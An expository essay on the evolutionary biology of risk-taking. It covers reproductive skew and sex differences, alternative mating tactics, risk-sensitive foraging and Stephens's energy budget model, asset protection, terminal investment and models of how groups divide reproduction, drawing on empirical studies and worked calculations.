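If competition for mates generally makes males bolder, they should act more boldly than females when biologists test them with predators, strange objects or unfamiliar places. A 2022 meta-analysis by Lauren Harrison, Daniel Noble and Michael Jennions combined more than 2,100 comparisons from 220 species to examine sex differences in animal personality, meaning consistent differences in behaviour between individuals. It covered boldness, aggression, activity, sociability and exploration, and found no significant overall difference between males and females. The size difference between the sexes, used as a rough measure of sexual selection, did not predict where differences in behaviour would appear.

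This is a serious problem for the idea that skew makes males bold in general, but less so for the narrower idea that males accept danger when mates or growth are at stake. A male elephant seal may feed among sharks because he can grow there, yet be no quicker than a female to approach a strange object. Boldness is also closer to a willingness to face danger than to a preference for variable outcomes.

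The only direct way to test whether animals prefer variable rewards is to let them choose between steadier and more variable ones. In 2023, Lou Haux and colleagues reported such experiments with 86 chimpanzees, along with ratings by people who knew the animals. Males were more risk-prone than females, and risk-taking peaked in young adulthood. This pattern fits the evolutionary prediction, since male chimpanzees compete for rank and mates.

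But this is a comparison within one species, and male and female chimpanzees also differ in size, rank and experience, any of which could affect how they value food. A proper test of skew would offer both sexes the same choice between a safe and a risky option, with the same kind of food and the same average payoff, in several species that differ in how unequally males breed. If skew matters, the sex difference should be larger in species with more skew. A similar difference in monogamous species would point to some other cause.

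### Males who avoid the main contest

Even where a few males hold most of the females, other males can breed without fighting for a harem. In some species, for instance, large males guard females and small males mate with them by stealth. Biologists call these different ways of competing among males of one species *alternative mating tactics*.

*Paracerceis sculpta*, a marine isopod a few millimetres long that breeds inside sponges, has three inherited types of male. Large males guard harems in the sponge's cavities, medium-sized males resemble females and enter by imitating them, and tiny males slip in past the guard. In 1991 the biologists Stephen Shuster and Michael Wade reported that large males averaged about 1.5 mates and each of the other types about 1.4, with no significant difference. These averages included males that never mated. A large male with a full harem had far more mates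 than a typical male of the other types, but many large males had no harem.

We cannot tell from equal averages which tactic is steadier, because a sneaker might regularly father a few young or usually fail. But a simple calculation shows how skew could sustain a low-variance tactic. Suppose twenty males compete over females who bear fifty pups. One fighter wins the harem and fathers forty, while the sneakers divide the remaining ten as evenly as possible. With sixteen fighters and four sneakers, each type averages 2.5 pups. A fighter has a one in sixteen chance of fathering forty pups and otherwise fathers none, while every sneaker fathers two or three.

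The mixture is stable. If a fifth male started sneaking, sneakers would average two pups and fighters about 2.7, so fighters would become more common again. Even though one male fathers 80% of the pups in this colony, 20% of the males do best by not fighting. If sneakers could father half the pups, half the males would be sneakers.

Large harems leave openings for lower-ranking males. According to Le Boeuf and Laws, a single male elephant seal can control a harem of up to about 100 females, but he cannot keep all his rivals out of a larger one, and lower-ranking males take up places around the edge. Waiting there is not necessarily safe or steady, since these males may still fight and most may still fail to mate. Whether waiting is a low-variance tactic depends on how much their lifetime reproductive success varies.

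Males who mate out of sight can also make skew look greater than it is. In a behavioural study of California sea lions at three breeding sites, a small proportion of the males accounted for most of the observed copulations. But *Weak Polygyny in California Sea Lions*, which used genetic tests on two Mexican islands over three and four breeding seasons, reports only one male with more than two pups, and he had five. The two kinds of study mostly covered different colonies, so real differences between populations may explain part of the contrast. Still, where observers see only the males who hold territories, they may overestimate how much a male loses by not fighting for one.

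### The argument about young men

The psychologists Margo Wilson and Martin Daly applied the competition argument to humans in 1985, under the name *young male syndrome*. Women invest more in each child, through pregnancy and usually care, so men can gain more than women from additional partners and should compete harder for them. Wilson and Daly expected dangerous competition to be most common among young, unmarried men, who have the most to gain from status and the least to lose.

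Wilson and Daly's main evidence was a study of 690 killings in Detroit in 1972. Fischer and Hills report in *The Baby Effect and Young Male Syndrome* that unmarried men made up 73% of the offenders over the age of fourteen. Wilson and Daly concluded that a "taste for risk" was mainly a male attribute and that the presence of competing peers encouraged it. In later work they found that it was weaker among married men and stronger again among the divorced and widowed. Cautious men might be more likely to marry, which could explain why husbands take fewer risks than unmarried men, but it less easily explains why widowers take more risks than husbands.

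However, killings are evidence about danger and aggression, not about spread. Fischer and Hills used a task in which people could lose only their winnings. Eighty students in Basel inflated balloons on a screen, earning points with each pump but losing that balloon's points if it burst. In some rounds they saw a photograph of a man, a woman or a baby and imagined sharing their earnings with that person. Men pumped more than women overall, although the difference was not significant in rounds without a picture. Men pumped about 9% more when paired with another man than when alone, and women pumped less when paired with a baby.

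The results match the predictions, but the task does not isolate a preference for variable earnings, because an extra pump also changes a player's average earnings. A cautious player may stop so early that one more pump would raise the average, so someone who pumps more could just be earning more. The partners were also imaginary, and seeing a photograph in a laboratory is very different from meeting a rival in a bar.

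Critics object that there may be no general taste for risk to explain. The Nautilus essay *The Hidden Sexism of How We Think About Risk* describes work by Elke Weber and colleagues, who asked several hundred American students about financial, health, recreational, social and ethical risks. Students who were more willing to take one kind of risk were not consistently more willing to take another. A separate meta-analysis found that men took more risks on average, but about half of the differences were very small, and in 20% of cases women took more. If the gap evolved to help men win mates, one would expect it to widen after puberty, but it did not clearly do so. Women were also more likely than men to say they would accept a small fixed loss for a small chance of a benefit, such as by trying to sell a finished screenplay to Hollywood. Such choices widen the spread of possible outcomes but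 involve very little danger.

Defenders of the evolutionary account can reply that selection might favour risk only where success brings status or mates. Fischer and Hills cite an experiment by Ermer and colleagues in which men took more risks in matters relevant to status but not in others. This version of the theory fits the evidence that risk-taking varies by domain, but it is harder to test unless researchers decide which domains count before they see the results.

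The other main objection is that men and women may perceive risks differently. Weber and colleagues found that men and women who saw the same risks and benefits in an activity were equally likely to take it up. Men took some risks more often because they judged them less serious or more rewarding. Culture can influence such judgements. In a survey of more than 1,500 American households, James Flynn and colleagues found that white men rated hazards such as nuclear power and smoking as less serious than everyone else did, including other men. A Swedish survey of nearly 1,500 households found that native men and women perceived risks very similarly.

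These surveys are strong evidence that not every difference between men and women is inherited. An evolved contribution is still possible, because selection could act on how people perceive danger as well as how they respond to it. People's opinions about nuclear power are also weak evidence of whether a young man will back down in front of his friends. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to compare the same choice across societies with different norms and degrees of competition for partners.

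Reproductive skew itself gives less reason to expect extreme risk-taking in humans than in elephant seals. Staerk and colleagues found a smaller survival gap between the sexes in humans than in chimpanzees and gorillas, and suggest that sexual selection on men has been weaker. According to Nautilus, the males with hundreds of mates in the popular argument are red deer and a few emperors. Most men have never had a realistic chance of having that many mates, so the prospect cannot have accounted for much of what they stood to gain by taking risks.

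## Hunger and the energy budget rule

Biologists can easily give an animal a choice between two food sources with the same average yield but different variability, whereas they can't give a male elephant seal a similar choice between harems. They have run these food experiments with birds, mammals, fish and insects, and they call an animal's foraging *risk-sensitive* if its choices depend on the variability of the food as well as on the average.

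The energy budget rule, the best-known theory of when foragers take risks, predicts that a forager will avoid risk when its expected intake covers its needs and seek risk when it does not. The reasoning is sound for an animal that meets the rule's assumptions, but most experiments have not found that animals switch in this way.

### The junco experiments

Before 1980, foraging theorists usually assumed that natural selection had made animals maximise their average energy intake, which would leave them indifferent to how much that intake varied. There were already signs that real animals were not indifferent. Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, recalls that psychologists, who often worked with very hungry birds and mammals, had found that their subjects usually preferred variable rewards. Field biologists had found that nectar-feeding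 insects with plenty of food and hummingbirds that dominated their rivals preferred constant rewards, a difference that hunger could explain.

Thomas Caraco, Steven Martindale and Thomas Whittam published the first direct test in 1980. Seven yellow-eyed juncos, which are small North American songbirds, each chose between a feeding station that always supplied the same number of seeds and one where the number varied around the same average. Five birds were tested while food was arriving fast enough to cover their needs for the next 24 hours, and all five preferred the fixed station. The four birds tested while food was arriving too slowly preferred the variable station. Two birds were tested in both conditions and switched preference.

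Caraco's follow-up on dark-eyed juncos used more tests. A 19-gram junco at 10 °C with ten hours of light ate 765 millet seeds a day to keep its weight steady. It ate 163 of them in the first 90 minutes, which left 602 for the remaining eight and a half hours. Caraco then removed the food for one, two or four hours before supplying seeds at a controlled rate. The table shows the results and the number of seeds a bird could expect by the end of the day at that rate.

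| Energy budget | Hours without food | Seeds per hour afterwards | Expected seeds (602 needed) | Tests | Fixed preferred | No preference | Variable preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 120 | 900 | 34 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Roughly balanced | 2 | 90 | 585 | 30 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Negative | 4 | 60 | 270 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

Each test began with 24 training trials, in which only one station had food, and continued with 25 free choices. The fixed station always supplied the same number of seeds, such as three, and the variable station supplied one of two equally likely amounts, such as none or six. Caraco counted a preference only if the bird chose the same station at least 18 times.

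These striking results come from only four birds, with three in each series. The 84 tests are therefore much better evidence of how these individuals behaved than of how dark-eyed juncos behave in general. Two of the birds went through the positive, negative and balanced series in that order. Their consistent preference for the variable station disappeared in the last series, so they had not simply grown to like it with experience.

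In another experiment, Caraco and other colleagues used temperature to change the birds' energy needs instead of changing their food. *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences* (Bateson, 2002) calls this 1990 study the clearest demonstration of the effect. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between three seeds and an even chance of none or six. They were risk-averse at 19 °C, when an average of three seeds per trial was enough to maintain their weight, and risk-prone at 1 °C, when it was not.

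### Stephens's model

In 1981 David Stephens explained why such a switch could save a small bird's life. His bird feeds until dusk, cannot feed at night, and dies before morning unless its energy reserves at dusk exceed a requirement R. Each way of feeding leads to reserves x that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out the derivation in full. The probability of starving is

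P(x ≤ R) = Φ(z), with z = (R − μ)/σ.

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the requirement exceeds the expected reserves. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies no more than z standard deviations above its mean. Since Φ rises with z, the bird is most likely to survive if it makes z as small as possible.

For a bird that needs 100 units, the chances of survival are as follows.

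| Expected reserves | Spread of 5 | Spread of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2% | 31% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 110 | 98% | 69% |

A bird that expects 90 units must do 10 units better than average to survive. This happens about once in 44 nights with a spread of 5 (two standard deviations) and almost one night in three with a spread of 20 (half a standard deviation). A bird that expects 110 units dies only if it does at least 10 units worse than average, so the larger spread is more dangerous for it.

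The general result follows from how z changes with the spread:

∂z/∂σ = (μ − R)/σ².

This is positive if μ is greater than R, so more spread makes starvation more likely, and negative if μ is less than R, so more spread makes it less likely. A bird with a positive budget should therefore choose the option with the smallest spread, and a bird with a negative budget should choose the one with the largest. When μ equals R, all options with any spread give a 50% chance of starvation, which fits the finding that Caraco's juncos were often indifferent on a balanced budget.

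The formula also shows how much average food a bird should give up for a better spread. An average of 90 units with a spread of 20 gives the same z as an average of 97.5 units with a spread of 5, so a hungry bird should give up as much as 7.5 units on average to get the larger spread. A bird expecting 110 units with a spread of 20 would do just as well with 102.5 units and a spread of 5.

Stephens's model makes several assumptions that can each fail in nature. The bird has a fixed deadline and knows the mean and spread of each option. In the standard version, the means are equal and the bird chooses once for the whole day. It can die only by starving at night, and it gains nothing from reserves beyond R.

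### When the bird can choose again

Suppose a bird needs 20 units of energy by dusk and has three meals left. At each meal it can take a sure 5 units or an even chance of 0 or 10. Three sure meals would bring only 15 units, so its budget is negative. If it had to commit in advance to the same option for all three meals, it should gamble. It would then have a 50% chance of winning at least twice and surviving.

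A bird that can decide meal by meal does better. It should gamble first. If it wins, it needs only 10 more units, and two sure meals will supply them. If it loses, it needs 20 more and has to win both of the remaining gambles, which has a probability of 25%. Its overall chance of survival is

½ × 1 + ½ × ¼ = 62.5%.

Alasdair Houston and John McNamara showed in 1982 that the budget rule still holds when a bird can choose repeatedly, provided that the bird reapplies it at each choice by comparing the reserves it needs at dusk with those it can now expect. The optimal bird therefore stops gambling after a win and continues after a loss.

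Repeated choice also changes the fitness function. At dusk the function is a single step, because a bird either has enough energy or does not. With two of these meals to come, a bird that needs 10 more units is safe, one that needs 15 has a 50% chance, and one that needs 20 has a 25% chance. Extra energy therefore improves the chances of survival even for a bird well short of its requirement. Houston and Rosenström explain that the step becomes a smooth S-shaped curve while there is still time to feed. If the bird has to survive a series of days, energy above the threshold is also valuable, because a bird that only just survives one night starts the next day with almost nothing, though each further unit adds less.

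Experimenters have seldom tested what these calculations predict about the order of choices. A bird with a negative budget that gambles and loses is even further below its requirement, so under the rule it should never switch to the safe option after a loss. Yet many animals do switch after losing. Rats that have just won a gamble are very likely to choose it again, and monkeys and people often repeat a choice after a win and abandon it after a loss. Houston and Rosenström regard this pattern, known as win–stay, lose–shift, as evidence against the rule. This evidence is indirect, because a well-kept laboratory animal may be far from starvation. An animal might also repeat a choice after a win because it is learning which option is better. A stronger test would follow the successive choices of small birds that were close to their requirement as dusk approached.

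The prediction also changes if a bird can starve during the day. Lim and colleagues describe a model in which the bird dies if its reserves fall to a lower limit while it is feeding. When reserves are close to that limit and many hours of daylight remain, the bird may do best to avoid risk even though its budget is negative. A bad result would kill it at once, while a modest but steady intake keeps it alive long enough to try something else. As dusk approaches, surviving the night matters more, and the best choice moves closer to that in Stephens's model.

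### Thirty-five tests of the rule

By 1996, Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson had found 59 studies of risk-sensitive foraging in 28 species, and in most of them the animals responded to variability. Bateson later wrote of a "strong suggestion" that animals tended to be risk-averse on positive energy budgets and risk-prone on negative ones, but she called the empirical support for the energy budget rule patchy.

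Her own work with starlings illustrates the difficulty. In one experiment she describes, birds that were clumsy at using the food hopper, and so got less food, were more risk-prone than efficient birds. The rule predicts this, but nobody had controlled how much the birds ate, and clumsy starlings may differ from efficient ones in other ways. In two later experiments, researchers did manipulate food intake, and it had no effect on the birds' attitude to risk.

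In 2013, Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed 35 studies in which experimenters had manipulated energy budgets and measured preferences between fixed and variable amounts. Only 10 found the predicted switch. The proportion of failures had risen over time, and the true proportion may be higher still, because researchers are more likely to publish positive results. In *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* (2018), Andrews, Nettle and colleagues still described the support for the rule as weak.

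Ten successes are still more than one would expect if hunger had no effect. If each study had a 2.5% chance of finding the predicted switch by accident, 35 studies would produce about one success, and ten successes would take about 400 studies. Unpublished failures are therefore unlikely to account for all the successes, although a study that tests several gambles or groups of animals has more than one chance to find a switch by accident. Hunger probably makes some animals more risk-prone under some conditions, but the rule does not identify which animals or conditions.

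Lim and colleagues also divide the same 35 studies by whether the animals avoided risk. Eight found consistent risk aversion whatever the animals' energy budget, eleven found some risk aversion, and sixteen found none. Kacelnik and El Mouden favor an explanation based on how animals perceive and remember food, which predicts consistent risk aversion when the amount of food varies. By this count, their explanation fits eight studies, slightly fewer than the ten that fit the budget rule.

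Kacelnik and El Mouden also argued that researchers should never have expected the early experiments to support the rule. The bird in Stephens's model knows the probabilities, but a real bird has to learn them from experience. Caraco's juncos visited each station only twelve times before each test, and in those visits they had to learn how the rewards varied and whether food was arriving fast enough to last them through the night. Andrews and colleagues gave almost all of their starlings at least 1,000 trials to learn what each option supplied.

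This argument explains the failures well, but it makes the successes more puzzling. If the juncos had too little information to apply the rule, something else must have made them switch. They may have inherited a tendency to choose variable food when hungry, which would require no calculation. Such a tendency could have evolved for the reason Stephens gave and still fail in a laboratory.

Caraco reports a similar suggestion from a reviewer. The experiments imitated a good environment that suddenly deteriorated, whereas an animal in a permanently poor environment might do better to reduce its energy needs, if it can, and continue to avoid risk. Houston and Rosenström likewise caution that when an animal fails to switch as expected, the experimenter may have misjudged the conditions to which it is adapted. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the rule less useful for prediction unless biologists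 can determine those conditions before the experiment.

### A gradual version of the rule

Lim and colleagues think the usual way of counting successes and failures is too strict. Stephens's model gives the best choice, but it also shows how much an animal loses by choosing wrongly, and often the loss is tiny. They measure the strength of selection by the difference in survival between a variable option and a fixed one with the same mean:

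Δf = f(μ, σ) − f(μ, 0),

where f is the probability of surviving the night. A positive value favours the variable option and a negative value the fixed one. For a bird that needs 100 units and can choose either a fixed amount or a spread of 20, the values are as follows.

| Expected reserves | Survival with the fixed option | Survival with the variable option | Δf, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
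| 40 | 0% | 0.1% | +0.1 |
| 60 | 0% | 2% | +2 |
| 90 | 0% | 31% | +31 |
| 99 | 0% | 48% | +48 |
| 101 | 100% | 52% | −48 |
| 110 | 100% | 69% | −31 |
| 140 | 100% | 98% | −2 |

Whether a bird gambles matters most when its expected reserves are close to the requirement. At 140 units, a bird that always gambles survives almost as often as one that never gambles, so there is little selection against gambling. Lim and colleagues conclude that far from the requirement, risk aversion, risk-proneness and indifference are all compatible with the model.

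Some evidence supports a gradual effect. Rufous hummingbirds with positive budgets became more risk-averse as their expected reserves approached the survival threshold and more risk-prone as those reserves moved away from it. Starlings with positive budgets became more risk-averse as falling temperatures raised their energy needs. These results are more informative than a finding of indifference because a change in the opposite direction would have counted against the gradual rule.

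The gradual version may also explain why the rule has tended to fail in larger species, a pattern that Kacelnik and Bateson noticed in 1996. A 3.5-gram rufous hummingbird has to feed every 10 to 15 minutes all day, and a few bad choices could leave it without enough energy for a cold night. A larger animal can usually survive a day with little food, so one day's gamble hardly changes its chance of starving.

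Caraco's dark-eyed juncos are harder to fit into this account, because they had strong preferences where the model predicts almost none. On the negative budget they could expect 270 seeds by the end of the day. The best variable options gave nothing or twice the fixed amount, so a bird that won every gamble would have had 540 seeds, still short of the 602 it needed. If 602 seeds were the survival threshold, both stations led to certain death. Yet the three birds chose the variable station between 77% and 92% of the time on average.

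On the positive budget the birds could expect 900 seeds a day. If a bird had always chosen the most variable option Caraco offered in that series, which gave either no seeds or ten, its daily total would have had a standard deviation of only about 67 seeds. The requirement was more than four standard deviations below the average, so the bird would have had less than a one in 100,000 chance of falling short. The birds still showed a clear preference for the fixed station in most of the tests.

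A possible answer is that 602 seeds was not the survival threshold. Caraco had measured how much a junco eats to keep its weight constant, and a bird that eats less may lose weight but survive. Two juncos went through eight tests each on the negative budget and were still alive for the next series. The true threshold could therefore have been much closer to 270 seeds, where gambling might have helped. But a lower threshold would have been even further below the 900 seeds the birds could expect on the positive budget, which would make their caution there harder to explain.

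This uncertainty is a serious problem for the gradual rule, because researchers who do not know where the threshold is can attribute any failure to weak selection and any success to strong selection. Lim and colleagues propose a better test, which is to measure the same individuals' preferences over a wide range of expected reserves. The preference for the fixed option should be strongest just above the threshold, and the preference for the variable option just below it. The test would be demanding if the threshold were estimated independently, because the rule would then predict where the preference reverses as well as the direction of the change.

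Even a correct estimate of the survival threshold may not be enough to predict an animal's choice, because Stephens's model includes only survival. When the choice hardly affects survival, a small effect on something else, such as breeding, can determine which option is best. Houston and Rosenström note that the two-step curve described earlier, with separate thresholds for survival and breeding, can account for an experiment in which rufous hummingbirds preferred a moderate spread to both a small and a large one. Stephens's model cannot produce that result, because the best choice in it is always the smallest or largest spread available.

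### How far the rule extends

Some researchers have applied the budget rule far beyond small birds in winter. In 2014, the psychologist Sandeep Mishra proposed that decision-makers should take risks whenever they are far from a goal, even one such as buying something they want. Houston and Rosenström reply that low reserves do not always make gambling the best choice. In Stephens's own model, a bird that expects only 40 of the 100 units it needs gains almost nothing by gambling, and a lethal limit during the day can make gambling harmful. People who fall short of what they want also seldom face a cut-off below which everything they have is worthless.

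In 2016, Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh divided the roots of individual pea plants between two pots with the same average concentration of nutrients. The concentration was constant in one pot and varied in the other. When the average was low, the plants grew more root in the variable pot, and when it was high, they grew more in the constant one. This looks like the switch that the energy budget rule predicts and that many experiments on animals had failed to find. Some commentators suggested that peas were more rational than animals.

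Houston and Rosenström accept that the plants responded to variability, but not that the budget rule explains why. In Stephens's model only the total amount of food matters, so a bird that eats well in the morning and badly in the afternoon ends up in the same state as one that does the reverse. But a plant that receives nutrients early can grow roots that help it gather more later, so its final size depends on the order in which the nutrients arrive. Nobody has worked out the best response to variability under those conditions.

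They are equally sceptical of attempts to infer a species' attitude to risk from its way of life. Some researchers have argued that wolves should be more risk-prone than dogs because hunting is less predictable than scavenging. Others have argued that lemurs should be risk-averse because Madagascar's climate is unpredictable. The two arguments start from the same premise, an unpredictable food supply, and reach opposite conclusions. An animal can also cope with an unpredictable supply by storing food or using less energy, without changing its preference between fixed and variable amounts.

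Animals' choices also follow no simple pattern. The 1996 review found that animals were mostly risk-averse or indifferent when amounts varied. Houston and Rosenström list later experiments in which rats, macaques, gorillas, orangutans and people preferred an even gamble to a sure amount equal to its average. Choices can differ between settings even within a species. Rhesus macaques have repeatedly been risk-prone in laboratory tests, but they were risk-averse when foraging in a large enclosure. Gorillas and orangutans were risk-prone when a reward lay under one of several cups, but indifferent when a single cup had the same chance of holding it.

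Houston and Rosenström conclude that the evidence supports no simple general account of risk-sensitive foraging, whether it starts from evolution or from how animals process information. The evolutionary approach yields no simple rule because the curve relating energy to fitness can have many shapes and depends on the animal's environment as well as its hunger.

The threshold argument is still mathematically valid, but the rule has a poor record of predicting what a particular hungry animal will choose. To predict this better, researchers would need to know how close the animal is to starvation, how much time it has left to feed and what it has learned about its options. They would also need to report each animal's choices in order, because a session average cannot show whether the animal gambled after losses or only after wins.

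## How condition, rank and future breeding change what an animal risks

A bird that dies before its first spring loses all its breeding seasons, while one that dies after its last loses none. The simplest version of the energy budget rule leaves out this difference and gives surviving the night the same value for every bird. *Residual reproductive value* is the number of offspring an animal can still expect to have. Cooper and Blumstein (2015), in *Escape behavior*, point out that it falls to zero when a predator kills the animal. An animal with a higher residual reproductive value therefore loses more by dying.

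### What an animal stands to lose

Suppose that an act brings g extra offspring on average but carries a chance d of death, and that V is the animal's residual reproductive value. An animal that holds back can expect V more offspring, and one that acts can expect g + (1 − d)V. Acting is therefore better when

g > d × V.

Biologists call this the *asset-protection principle*, a name from a 1994 paper by C. W. Clark. Consider an act that brings one extra offspring but carries a 20% chance of death. A young animal that can expect ten more offspring should refuse, because it would lose two on average to gain one. An old animal that can expect only two more should accept, because it would lose only 0.4 on average. For this gain, the young animal should accept at most a 10% chance of death, and the old one up to 50%.

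The formula assumes that the animal keeps the gain even if it dies, as a male does if he mates just before a predator catches him. If the animal has to survive to benefit, like the male who sought an extra mate in the earlier example, the limit is g/(V + g). The two limits then fall to 9% and 33%.

*Recent models for adaptive personality differences* stresses that "risk-taking" in this literature means accepting danger. Neither animal's choice shows a preference for or against variable outcomes.

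Age is only a rough guide to residual reproductive value, which rises until breeding begins and then declines. Of the 91 male northern elephant seal pups mentioned earlier, 19 reached breeding age, so a newborn male could expect only about a fifth as many offspring as a male who had just reached that age.

In *Asset protection in juvenile salmon*, Reinhardt (2002) summarises Clark's model, in which animals should become more cautious as they build up their assets, but should generally accept more danger late in the feeding season. A young salmon that hides from a predator early in the season can make up the lost meal later, but one that hides near the end may not get another chance.

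Differences in boldness that arise from asset protection can last a long time, because the gains from everyday boldness are often small compared with the initial differences between animals. Animals with little to lose are bolder and should gather more food as a result, but they catch up with the others and become equally cautious only if these gains are large enough.

### Poor condition

An animal's condition affects all three quantities in the formula. A thin animal usually has fewer future offspring to lose, and it gains more from a meal, so it should accept more danger. But it may also be slower or weaker, which makes the same act more dangerous for it. *State-dependent safety* is the idea that strong animals take more apparent risks because they are safer.

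Suppose a thin fish can expect four more offspring and a meal would add two, while a well-fed fish can expect ten and a meal would add half an offspring. If a fish must survive to benefit from the meal, the thin fish should accept up to a 33% chance of death and the well-fed fish up to 4.8%. If feeding in the open carries a 10% chance of death for both, only the thin fish should feed there. If the chance is 40% for the thin fish and 3% for the well-fed one, only the well-fed fish should, and an observer might call it bold although it is in much less danger.

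In *Poor nutritional condition promotes high-risk behaviours*, Moran, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues combined 1,297 comparisons from 126 studies in which experimenters changed animals' diets and then recorded how the animals responded to predators, strange objects or unfamiliar places. On average, poorly fed animals took about 26% more risks than well-fed ones (95% confidence interval 15% to 38%). Allowing for shared ancestry among the species widened the interval to 9% to 46%.

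Poor feeding had the largest effect when animals had to feed near a predator or its cues, slightly more than doubling risk-taking. Moran and colleagues had expected poorly fed animals to be more cautious around predators because of state-dependent safety. Instead, these animals took more risks on average in every type of test, although in most types the effect was too uncertain to rule out zero. Poor feeding increased risk-taking by about the same amount in females (16%) and males (13%), so these experiments provide no evidence that condition matters more to the sex that usually has the greater reproductive skew.

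Hunger seems to affect how much danger animals accept more consistently than it affects their choices between fixed and variable food, where most tests of the energy budget rule failed. But the 26% estimate may be too high. In studies whose results Moran and colleagues could get only by writing to the researchers, the effect was about 11% and compatible with zero, which suggests that journals favour positive results. A poor diet also both lowers an animal's prospects and makes food more valuable to it, and the experiments cannot separate these two reasons for a thin animal to be bold.

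In *Life stage shapes condition-dependent foraging under predation risk in an electric fish*, Poon and Crampton (2026) studied the sand knifefish of Amazonian streams, which lives for up to two years and breeds only in a single season near the end of its life. It feeds at night but usually buries itself in the sand under moonlight, when predators can see it. Poon and Crampton kept 23 adults and 21 juveniles under artificial moonlight and varied their food. On full-moon nights, thin adults stayed active longer than well-fed adults, but condition made no detectable difference among juveniles.

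None of the adults had bred yet, so they still had all their offspring to lose. The thin adults were probably bold because they had little time left to gain weight before their only breeding season, whereas thin juveniles had about a year. In the meta-analysis, however, diet had a clearer effect in juveniles than in adults. Age alone therefore does not determine how strongly condition affects an animal's choices, and the time left to recover may matter more.

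### Investing in the last brood

An animal can also shorten its life by working harder at reproduction. The *terminal investment* hypothesis predicts that animals with few future offspring to lose will put more effort into the current brood. Suppose that extra effort now would produce one more offspring but reduce the animal's residual reproductive value, the number of future offspring it can expect, by 30%. An animal that expects five more offspring would lose 1.5 and should hold back. If an infection halves that expectation to 2.5, the animal would lose only 0.75 and should make the extra effort. The effort is worthwhile below about 3.3 expected offspring. An animal should therefore save its strength when a threat is mild and breed as hard as it can when the threat is severe.

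Most experiments on this prediction imitate an infection with something harmless, such as dead bacteria or a piece of nylon, because a real infection could weaken the animal and hide any extra effort. When Camille Bonneaud and colleagues vaccinated female house sparrows, the vaccinated birds were more likely to replace a lost clutch and raised heavier nestlings. A 2017 review that counted significant results concluded that the evidence for terminal investment was substantial.

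Foo, Lagisz and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of immune challenges on the mean and variance*, analysed 96 papers on 54 species and found no overall effect of simulated infection on reproductive investment. Animals with a simulated infection invested about 5% less in reproduction than the others, with a confidence interval from 9% less to 1% more. Old animals responded more positively than young ones, as the hypothesis predicts, but this difference was no longer significant under another standard measure of effect size. In Pacific field crickets, age triggered terminal investment but an immune challenge did not (*Age, but not an immune challenge, triggers terminal investment*).

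The lack of an overall effect does not refute the hypothesis. A dead bacterium may be too weak a threat to push most animals past the switch point, and responses in opposite directions could cancel out. But researchers who do not know where the switch point lies can explain either result after the fact, much as they can with an unknown starvation threshold. The hypothesis can also be challenged in theory, because if animals die from accumulated bodily damage and breeding adds to it, most animals under threat may leave more offspring by putting less effort into breeding.

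### Fights to the death and the choice to give way

The clearest cases of animals with nothing to lose are contests in which the loser will never breed. *Game theory in biology* describes newly emerged honeybee queens, which fight to the death even though they are probably related. At most one of them can inherit the colony. If winning is worth W offspring, withdrawing is worth L, and a loser dies, an animal with a chance p of winning should fight when

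p × W > L.

If a queen would have no offspring after withdrawing, even a very weak one should fight, since any chance of winning is better than none. If withdrawing would bring one offspring and winning twenty, she should fight only if her chance of winning is above 5%. Fights between male fig wasps also cause more severe injuries in species where fewer females emerge from each fig.

When a male has many rivals, killing one can be pointless even if the prize is very large. *Steinernema longicaudum* is a tiny parasitic worm, a nematode, that breeds inside insects, and one dead insect can yield up to 300,000 young. *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* reports that when males that had developed from the invading stage, which meet few rivals, were paired, one killed the other in more than half of the pairs. Males of the type that grows up inside the insect, where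 rivals are numerous, showed little evidence of killing. In the winner-take-all contests described earlier, a larger group made gambling more attractive because one lucky draw could beat everyone at once, but a nematode has to defeat its rivals one by one. With an even chance in each fight, it would beat three in a row one time in eight, but twenty in a row only about one time in a million.

Low-ranking animals also have less reason to fight if they can breed without winning. In *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, Leimar and Bshary (2022) simulated groups of eight animals that learned from their fights whom to challenge and whom to avoid. Fighting costs tended to be higher when rank determined more of the reproduction and when the top ranks had a larger share of it.

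In some simulations, however, the survivors shared 80% of the offspring equally and the top animal received the rest. If all eight survived, each had 1.6 offspring without winning anything, and the top animal had another 3.2. The lowest-ranking animals then fought less than the top ones. Selection had favoured a strong tendency to give way to new opponents after a defeat, which Leimar and Bshary call an opt-out effect. By avoiding fights, a weak animal can protect a guaranteed share of reproduction, such as a sneaking male might obtain.

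### How groups divide reproduction

In many species of birds, mammals and insects, some adults help raise others' young and have few or none of their own. Biologists use models of reproductive skew to try to explain why these helpers accept such a small share of the reproduction. In *concession* models, a dominant animal lets a subordinate reproduce just enough to make staying worthwhile. In *contest* models, the two compete for shares, and the effort this takes reduces the number of young they raise together.

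Nonacs and Hager (2011), in *The past, present and future of reproductive skew theory and experiments*, set out the condition on which the concession models rest. Let k be the number of young that the pair raises together, D and S the numbers that the dominant and the subordinate would each raise alone, r their relatedness and p the subordinate's share. Staying is worthwhile for the subordinate if

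k[p + r(1 − p)] ≥ S + rD.

Whether a subordinate does better by staying or leaving depends on her own young, counted in full, plus the dominant's young, weighted by their relatedness (r). For example, a pair might raise eight young together, while alone the dominant would raise four and the subordinate two. An unrelated subordinate then needs at least a quarter of the eight to match the two she could raise alone. If the two are full sisters (r = 0.5), extreme skew can arise without either animal gambling or fighting. The subordinate does as well by staying, even with no young of her own, as by leaving, because half of the dominant's eight young equals the two she would raise alone plus half of the dominant's four.

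These models have a poor record of predicting skew within groups. Under the models, skew should fall within the calculated range and change with relatedness and competitive ability, but Nonacs and Hager found that the data "relatively rarely supported" these predictions. The models did better at explaining differences between populations or species. In *Reproductive skew in cooperative breeding* (2019), Nonacs adds that a growning number of studies find that helpers would probably have done better by breeding alone. The models also omit many factors that matter in nature, such as a shortage of breeding sites, the chance to inherit the group, and parents who force their offspring to help.

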